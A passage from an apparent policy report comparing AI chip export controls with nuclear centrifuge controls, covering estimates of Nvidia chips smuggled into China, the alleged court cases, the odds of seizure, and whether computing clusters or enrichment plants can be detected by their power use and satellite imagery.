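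Other writers give foreign supply more weight. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan's network. Voûte and Lincy find that trade restrictions and sanctions slowed Iran's work, especially on more powerful machines, although the effect declined as Iran learned to make more for itself. Union Carbide's study supports both sides. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the study found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

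It is harder to establish how long the controls delayed each program. Iran took 19 years to get from Khan's first help to its first full cascade, but controls cannot account for the whole period because Iran did not begin research in earnest until the late 1990s. Six years passed between Libya's first P-1 components in 1991 and the 1997 delivery. The embargo caused part of that delay, but Libya did not go back to the network until 1995.

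Iran's slow start is also a problem for Kemp's argument, because Iran had Khan's drawings and samples and still took much longer than 15 Americans had. Kemp would probably blame management. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse. This concedes a good deal to supporters of controls, because it means that controls can still hold back the states least able to work around them.

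Controls can also increase the number of machines a state needs. Kemp's argument is about simple centrifuges. A state that can make nothing better than an IR-1 needs about 6,800 of them for one bomb a year, compared with 820 IR-6s. Restricting high-grade carbon fibre and precision machine tools may therefore force a state to build a plant several times larger, even if it cannot stop the state from building one.

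Fitzpatrick doesn't expect controls to stop a determined buyer with enough money, but he defends them because they make the trade too costly and risky for most suppliers. When the Eisenhower administration decided to keep centrifuge technology secret and control its export, Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone knew that this might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to the National Security Archive. A delay can be enough if the government seeking the bomb changes its mind, as Libya's did while it was still waiting for rotors.

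## Can accelerators be smuggled by the hundred thousand?

Smugglers have probably already moved AI chips by the hundred thousand. Prosecutors and reporters have described cases in which about 157,000 chips went to China illegally, or went missing abroad, by the end of 2025. Two buyers account for most of those chips. The most detailed estimate of the total is about three times as high. Prosecutors have proved very little of this in court.

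Iran used at most a few hundred centrifuges from Khan to learn how to build thousands. A Chinese developer that smuggles accelerators wants finished machines, so smugglers have to bring in every one it plans to use. Chinese companies do make AI chips, but developers have preferred American ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites data on 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

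### Seventy sellers and 140,000 chips

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist give a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that about 70 sellers in China were advertising banned Nvidia chips online, and its reporters verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for about half or double that number, a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that an average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, measured by ratio, gives

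75 sellers × 1,560 chips a year ≈ 118,000 chips

The number of sellers varies by a factor of four and the sales per seller by a factor of 59, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the sales, where the evidence is also weakest. From press reports, Grunewald and Fist calculated an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, which would make 14,000 chips in total. They assumed more because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The estimate therefore depends on how common such large orders were.

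A search of three Chinese websites, done to check the result, found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for separate cards. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If those averages held for all the listings, the total would be about 98,000 chips. But few sellers gave any figure, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same stock.

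The model also includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips openly, keep some as cover and send the rest to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten companies might do this, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year. They put the chance that smugglers were using both routes in 2024 at only 20 percent. If later allegations are true, large buyers in Southeast Asia mattered much more than the model assumed.

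### Two ways to reach 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

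Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these two points and combined the results.

On the supply side, Epoch added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It then discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, an American server maker whose employees face charges, it counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case. For Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, it counted between none and all of 50,000 missing chips. It then cut everything by a further 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoint of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e.

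The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has been detected, which nobody knows. Epoch used a median of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. This is higher than the detection rates for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a regular smuggler also exposes that person's earlier shipments. Epoch gives the top of its range as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

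| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

This simplified calculation nearly reproduces Epoch's full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. So almost the whole range comes from the detection rate.

Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any mistake about the largest cases. Each H100e that remains after Epoch's case-by-case discounts adds 3.2 to the total at the median settings. The simplified total of 612,000 falls to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. The method may also overcount because it treats the known cases as a fair sample, when a scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to detect than a seller with a few dozen chips. If investigators have found most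 of the very large schemes, multiplying those schemes by four makes the total too high.

To estimate smuggling from the buyers' end, Epoch followed the CNAS method but widened the range for the number of sellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because there was less reporting that year. It also allowed for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million of this. Epoch assumed that sellers of this kind handle 82 percent of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

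The agreement between the two routes is encouraging but limited, because they use some of the same press reports and several cases appear in both. Going by the Financial Times figure, fewer chips may also have been smuggled in 2025 than the model implies. Epoch converts that $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 8,000 a month, while its own median for the whole year works out at 23,000 a month.

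ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has published a third estimate. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it into 2025. Epoch AI sets the estimates side by side, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
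| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch, both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e because Epoch assumes newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. All three estimates share much of their method, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings.

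Trade records show far fewer smuggled chips than Epoch's total. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by C4ADS, a nonprofit that tracks illicit trade. C4ADS traced $8.2 million of restricted chips through the purchasing records of Chinese institutions, and another $13.4 million through shipments in Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. At $35,000 a chip, that is about 600 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's total. C4ADS counted only transactions that named the chip, and smugglers have reason not to name it. Its figure shows how little of the trade appears in open records, so we can't use it to determine whether the true number is 200,000 or a million.

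### Does any estimate cover 2026?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for 2026 alone. The latest cumulative estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks chip production. In November 2026 it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, excluding models such as the H20 that complied with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each or 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each. That would be 3.8 million H100e if all the chips were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s.

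Both conversions assume that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, but a working server also powers memory, networking and fans. The computing hardware at Abilene uses about 2 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would support about 730,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100e. Even this lower figure exceeds the top of Epoch's interval for the end of 2025. Smuggling may have grown quickly in 2026, or SemiAnalysis may believe there was more of it in earlier years than Epoch does. SemiAnalysis hasn't published the number of chips or the mix of models, so outsiders cannot tell which. SemiAnalysis says the US Commerce Department has reached a conclusion similar to its own.

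US officials give a much lower figure of 115,000 smuggled chips, but this is a minimum. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites the figure from Bloomberg.

The supply also appears to have tightened during 2026. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese article based on Financial Times reporting, describes a new list of approved buyers that excluded more than half of Nvidia's Asian customers. A Chinese technology executive told the newspaper that domestic suppliers had sold out, even of weak chips that nobody had wanted before. The shortage suggests that smuggling had been supplying a noticeable share of the market. It is weaker evidence of how much still gets through, because demand was also rising.

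### What the known cases add up to

The main cases differ greatly in size and in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Allegation | Approximate chips | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and OBON | $2.5 billion of servers sold, of which $510 million reached China | 80,000 sold, 16,000 in the $510 million | Charges in March 2026; the main defendant denies them |
| Megaspeed | Chips imported but not found at its sites | 50,000 | Investigations open; the company denies wrongdoing |
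| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | 8,500 | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million of chips bound for Hong Kong and China | 4,500, of which 1,776 figure in a plea deal | A plea deal covers part of the case |
| Taiwan | 130 servers arranged, of which 74 reached China | 1,040 arranged, 590 arrived | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

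The chip counts for EarthMade and Gatekeeper assume $35,000 a chip, the price in one $7.6 million EarthMade order for 27 servers with eight H100s each.

The Super Micro case is the largest. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* describes the charges against co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager and a contractor. They allegedly sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to China. The company is "Company-1" in the indictment, and Bloomberg identifies it as OBON. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went to China between April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the other servers OBON ordered for the defendants went there, but they don't give an amount. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

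Prosecutors allege that OBON had nowhere to store or run so many servers, which is part of the evidence for the claim that most of them went elsewhere. Dent relays a figure of 100 megawatts for the data-centre space it lacked. At Abilene's 2 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 50,000 chips, and Epoch estimates that OBON bought about 80,000. These figures are consistent with the claim but don't show where the servers went.

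The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia's inspectors found equipment equal to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 is the difference between those two figures. Megaspeed would not let inspectors open certain boxes on a visit, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, so some of the missing chips may have been in them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Washington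 has put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which requires less evidence than a conviction.

Prosecutors allege that the owner of EarthMade, a small California computer company, sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork about the destination. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Epoch's list, published in April 2026, came out too early to include this case, which would raise the known total by only about 3 percent. But roughly two years passed between the sales and the arrest, so more cases from 2024 and 2025 will probably come out.

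Operation Gatekeeper is the best proven of the five and one of the smaller ones. The Justice Department announced it on 8 December 2025 (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). The smugglers in Texas allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from the goods. Epoch counts 1,776 H100s from one company in the case, Hao Global, because a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China.

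The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of Epoch's 282,000 H100e, or 89 percent. The cases in which reporters met individual dealers each involve a few thousand chips or fewer. The large total therefore depends on whether the accusations in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are true.

### Why the volume did not stop it

Hardly anyone has a lawful use for 10,000 centrifuge rotors, so a customs officer who finds that many has uncovered a weapons programme or something close to it. But an order for 10,000 AI chips is ordinary for a cloud company, which means smugglers can buy them openly from well-known manufacturers and commit a crime only when they send the servers containing them to China.

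Grunewald and Fist describe one case reported by The Information. A company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia, with its own website and email address. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, so the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and put the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Setting up a shell company takes a few days at most and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years.

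Nvidia rarely sells directly to the company that ends up running its chips. It sells to server makers, who may sell to distributors, who sell to data centres. Huang told the Senate that the smuggling took place further down this chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, he explained that Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the rules but sees little of later sales. Grunewald and Fist also see a problem with incentives. American law imposes criminal penalties on exporters only for wilful violations, so a company faces less legal risk if it asks few questions than if it asks and ignores the answers.

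Inspections have failed even when they took place. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas and used a hairdryer to take labels off the real servers. The inspectors are often local sales staff from Nvidia or Super Micro, according to GZERO Media, so they benefit from the sales. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

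The US government has few people to enforce the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million for enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers who sell 100,000 chips at 30 percent above the normal price would earn about $900 million before their own costs, about 16 times the bureau's enforcement budget. Reselling the chips within China is legal, so dealers there face little legal risk.

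Large orders do, however, seem to make smuggling easier to discover afterwards, though not much harder to carry out. OBON became conspicuous because it bought more servers than it could house, and the count at Megaspeed was tens of thousands of chips short. A buyer of 200 chips would not have stood out in either way.

### Nvidia's replies

Huang used to say that servers with advanced AI chips were too big to smuggle. A rack can weigh several thousand pounds. A hundred thousand chips would fill about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each. If each rack weighs two tonnes, the total is 2,800 tonnes, about 110 times the weight of the nuclear equipment Libya gave up. A large lorry could carry that in about 110 loads. If every eight chips needed a two-tonne machine, there would be 1,000 loads, or ten a week for two years.

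The Taiwanese case is more directly relevant to the argument. GZERO Media cites a New York Times report that the accused moved 74 servers, worth about $40 million, with forklifts and shipping containers. According to Tom's Hardware, they declared Japan as the destination. Smugglers can also take servers apart. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek used thousands of chips from equipment dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

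Huang has since conceded to the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," the Los Angeles Times reports in *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He maintains that Nvidia never knowingly diverted any.

Nvidia also argues that diversion is small in scale. In October 2026 an Israeli security company found 32 B300s, a banned Blackwell model, in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Nvidia replied that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and was "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing. The statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, adds that tens of millions of Nvidia chips are in service in approved countries.

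The percentage is plausible as a summary of the court cases. The shipments that prosecutors specifically say reached China, plus all of EarthMade's, total about 27,000 chips, or a little over a tenth of a percent of 20 million. If three-quarters of OBON's 80,000 chips went to China, the share rises to about a third of a percent.

But half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, and half a percent of 30 million is 150,000, which can be a lot for the buyer even if it is few for Nvidia. Court cases also cover only what investigators have found and prosecutors have chosen to charge, so they leave out Megaspeed. The comparison with China's domestic computing is the weakest part of the statement. Epoch AI finds that the chips in the alleged cases alone provide about a quarter as much computing power as China made itself or imported legally. Export controls aim to limit how much computing power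 China has, so comparing smuggled chips with China's supply is a better measure of the controls' success than comparing them with Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia also calls smuggling a losing proposition, because it provides no service or support for diverted machines. That is a real drawback for buyers, but people in the trade told reporters in 2024 that smuggled chips cost only moderately more than legal ones and arrived within weeks. Buyers would not pay a premium for chips that were worth little without support, and the premium would be larger if few chips were getting through.

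### What a 1 percent chance of seizure does

Suppose a network wants to send 100,000 chips to China in servers of eight, with 50 servers in each shipment. That makes 12,500 servers and 250 shipments. Suppose also that customs officers have a 1 percent chance of stopping each shipment, independently of the others. The real chance is unknown. The probability of at least one seizure is then

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92

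On average, officers would seize 1,000 chips, in two or three shipments, and the network would deliver the other 99,000. The network would have about a 96 percent chance of losing no more than 2 percent of the chips.

A government could therefore almost certainly have a seizure to announce while barely reducing the supply. Shipment size changes the chance of a seizure but not the expected loss. With 500 servers per shipment, there would be 25 shipments and a 22 percent chance of at least one seizure, but the expected loss would still be 1 percent. In practice, larger shipments may be more likely to attract attention.

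Seizures do much more if they lead investigators to the people behind the shipments. Suppose that the shipments go one after another and that the first seizure closes the network for good. The average number that arrive before then is

0.99 × (1 − 0.99^250) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 91

or about 36,000 chips. The smugglers can recover most of the difference by dividing the work. Ten separate networks with 25 shipments each, where a seizure closes only the network it hits, would deliver about 88,000.

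| What happens after a seizure | Chips delivered, on average |
|---|---|
| Shipments continue | 99,000 |
| The only network closes | 36,000 |
| One of ten separate networks closes | 88,000 |

The *BBC China* seizure had a large effect partly because Libya depended on one network for its whole plant. Chip smuggling has involved both a few very large buyers and dozens of small dealers. Shutting down one large buyer could cut supply by more than any plausible number of border seizures. But in the cases so far, investigators have usually acted after the chips were delivered, too late for arrests to stop the shipments. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the $510 million of shipments to China.

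### How many frontier runs is that?

The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 146,000 H100e for 100 days. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for four or five such runs at once. Its lower bound would be enough for two, and its upper bound for eleven. The median is also close to the 615,000 H100e that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, so a single Chinese developer with all the smuggled chips could have rivaled a leading American company in computing power at that time.

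No developer is known to have anywhere near that many smuggled chips. The buyers in the press reports include an electrical appliance company with 2,400 chips, universities with a few dozen, and dealers whose customers order 200 or 300 at a time. The largest delivery to a single named owner is the $510 million of servers that Tom's Hardware says went to Alibaba. If the servers held the average mix of chip models in the case, they amount to about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of what the example run needs. Alibaba would need 500 days to do the run on those chips alone, which is longer than any run that makes sense. It could combine them with chips it bought legally if it could make different chip models work together in one cluster.

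Chips held by many different owners are hard to combine into one cluster. Somebody would have to buy or requisition them, move them to a site with enough power and connect them with fast networking. The Chinese government could perhaps order this, but there is no public evidence that it has. Still, an order of 2,400 H100s contains more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3.

Staying at the frontier would require new smuggling on this scale every year. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e. In the earlier example, one developer that had just matched the frontier needed another 412,000 H100e within a year to keep up. A full year's smuggling would cover that developer's final training run, with little left for its experiments or for any other company in China.

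## Can a site large enough to matter be hidden?

A centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year is far easier to hide than a cluster for a frontier training run. The plant needs tens of kilowatts of electricity, about as much as a few dozen H100s, while the cluster needs more than 100 megawatts. But smaller clusters are much harder to find. Analysts who rely on satellite images have trouble recognising sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips.

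### Power, heat and floor space

Enriching natural uranium for one significant quantity takes about 5,400 SWU. Suppose each SWU takes 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, the lower figure gives

5,400 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 31 kW

and the higher one 62 kW. Early machines may be less efficient, but even at 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU the average would be only 185 kW. Ventilation and other equipment in the plant would add to these figures.

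*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need 120 MW, and the 146,000 in the example run need 175 MW, 2,800 to 5,700 times as much as the centrifuge plant. Newer chips narrow the gap a little. The Abilene site uses about 0.8 kW per H100e, so a cluster of such chips could do the example run on 118 MW.

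Most of the difference in power use comes from the individual machines. If 6,000 IR-1s use a total of 31 to 62 kW, each uses 5 to 10 watts, compared with 1,200 watts for an H100. The cluster also has 24 times as many machines. Both sites turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cluster has to remove thousands of times as much heat as the plant.

Floor space differs much less. Iran Watch allows about one square metre per centrifuge, based on the layout at Natanz. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives about 2,000 square metres for a site with 10,000 H100e. The table scales both figures linearly.

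| Site | Machines | Average power | Floor space (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb's worth a year, with IR-1s | 6,000 | 31–62 kW | 6,000 |
| One bomb's worth a year, at 5 SWU per machine | 1,080 | 31–62 kW | 1,080 |
| Small cluster | 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | 1,000 |
| Large cluster | 100,000 H100s | 120 MW | 20,000 |
| Example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 H100s | 175 MW | 29,000 |

The small cluster and the plant with better centrifuges take up about the same space, but the cluster uses 100 to 200 times as much power. Analysts can therefore search for the cluster's cooling equipment and electricity supply. They have much less to look for at a centrifuge plant once the digging is finished.

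### How Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon became known

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which the group described as a fuel plant. The Institute for Science and International Security then obtained satellite images and concluded in December that the site was for enrichment. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran was building underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, so the excavation was easy to see once someone knew where to look.

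Fordow was much smaller, and Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence on 25 September 2009, a few days after Iran mentioned a new plant in a letter to the IAEA. American officials said they had been following the site for several years. Iran Watch says Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need only about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres), roughly the area of two ice hockey rinks. With IR-1s, the plant would have delivered about 2,700 SWU a year, half of what is needed to enrich natural uranium for one bomb.

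North Korea itself revealed the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon when it invited Siegfried Hecker there in November 2010. He saw roughly 2,000 centrifuges in a building that had once made reactor fuel, in a nuclear complex that foreign analysts had studied in satellite images for years. His hosts told him they had begun work on the plant in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors.

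None of these plants is publicly known to have been discovered through its electricity use or heat. Intelligence agencies rarely explain how they find a site, though, so such signals may have helped at Fordow. These cases also include only plants that were found, so we can't use them to estimate how many others stayed hidden.

### Could Iran run a secret plant now?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Iran Watch argues that further enrichment is now more likely than ever to happen at secret sites. It calculates how long plants of three sizes would take to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, assuming a mix of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges and 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon.

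| Centrifuges | Floor space (m²) | Days from 60% feed | Days from 5% feed | Days from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 3,100 | 15 | 153 | 496 |
| 1,566 | 1,600 | 29 | 305 | 992 |
| 1,044 | 1,000 | 45 | 473 | 1,535 |

These are theoretical minimums that leave out the time needed to build the plant and install the machines. At 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the largest of the three would average 82 to 164 kilowatts, less power than 150 H100s use.

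Iran may have enough centrifuges for a hidden site large enough to matter. Before the strikes it had nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed but not running, and Iran Watch thinks some of them could have survived. Inspectors had also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops. If Iran then made 10 percent more advanced machines than it installed at its declared sites, it would have another 1,334 in storage. By Iran Watch's ratings, those 1,334 machines could deliver about 6,100 SWU a year, slightly more than is needed to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium.

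Time matters as much as size, because every day of operation is another chance for an informant to come forward or for someone to make a mistake. Suppose outsiders have a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the plant each day. The smallest plant in the table would then have a 4 percent chance of being discovered if it started from uranium already enriched to 60 percent, and a 78 percent chance if it started from natural uranium. The true daily risk is unknown, but halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time needed, so it makes discovery less likely only if it cuts the daily risk by more than half.

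Starting from natural uranium would also require a plant to convert it into gas, and that plant could be discovered too. The strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared conversion plant at Isfahan. They also showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme, which makes any secret plant riskier for Iran. The United States is now offering a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

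The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan is the clearest case of a site that inspectors cannot check. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the agency thinks also holds much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March that he could not tell whether the plant had centrifuges or was "simply an empty hall" (The National, *Nuclear site or ‘empty hall’?*, 2026).

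Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres from Natanz, poses a similar problem. The tunnels there are up to 100 metres deep in granite, and the United States did not bomb them in June 2025. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez and his colleagues at CSIS (2026) compared six years of images, the latest from 9 August, and found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. According to NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), they could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. They think the site could be used for a centrifuge assembly plant, which Iran announced for the area in 2020, or for uranium enrichment or work on uranium metal.

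CSIS also judged that the site did not appear to be enriching uranium yet, because certain visible activity was missing (Gulf News, *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). Missing activity is weaker evidence here than it would be for a data centre, because a thousand centrifuges need little power and produce little heat.

Late in November the Institute for Science and International Security identified another underground complex, at Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, describes at least four active tunnel entrances and a perimeter wall. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought it looked more like a missile base but said it was too early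 to tell. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) notes that nothing in the institute's assessment connects the site to Iran's enriched uranium.

Construction at Behjatabad began in December 2025, and the institute's images show the work almost from the start. Digging on this scale is hard to hide. But Iran has dug many tunnels for missiles and other military purposes, so finding a tunnel is weak evidence that it holds centrifuges.

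### How Epoch finds data centres

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for cleared land. They recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

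The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to about 212 MW.

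Such close agreement depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was far too high. Permits help catch these mistakes because they often list generators, buildings and owners. They are easier to find in some countries than others, and many American local governments put theirs online.

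As of 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The other 55 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. It generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 MW when complete, although it uses a lower threshold for other countries. It warns that smaller sites are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of computing capacity.

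At Abilene's efficiency, 100 MW supports about 124,000 H100e. The smallest site that could do the example run in 100 days is therefore just above the size at which Epoch's coverage starts to become less complete. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should do better than a research group working mainly from public sources, though how much better is secret.

### How small can a cluster be before analysts miss it?

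Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still detect most sites with 10,000 H100e, each drawing about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

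A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive outward sign. It draws about 100 kW, more than the estimate above for a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year.

Searching for a smaller site also means ruling out more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW cluster.

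The 10 MW limit comes largely from one test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that analysts may be able to find smaller sites with more effort.

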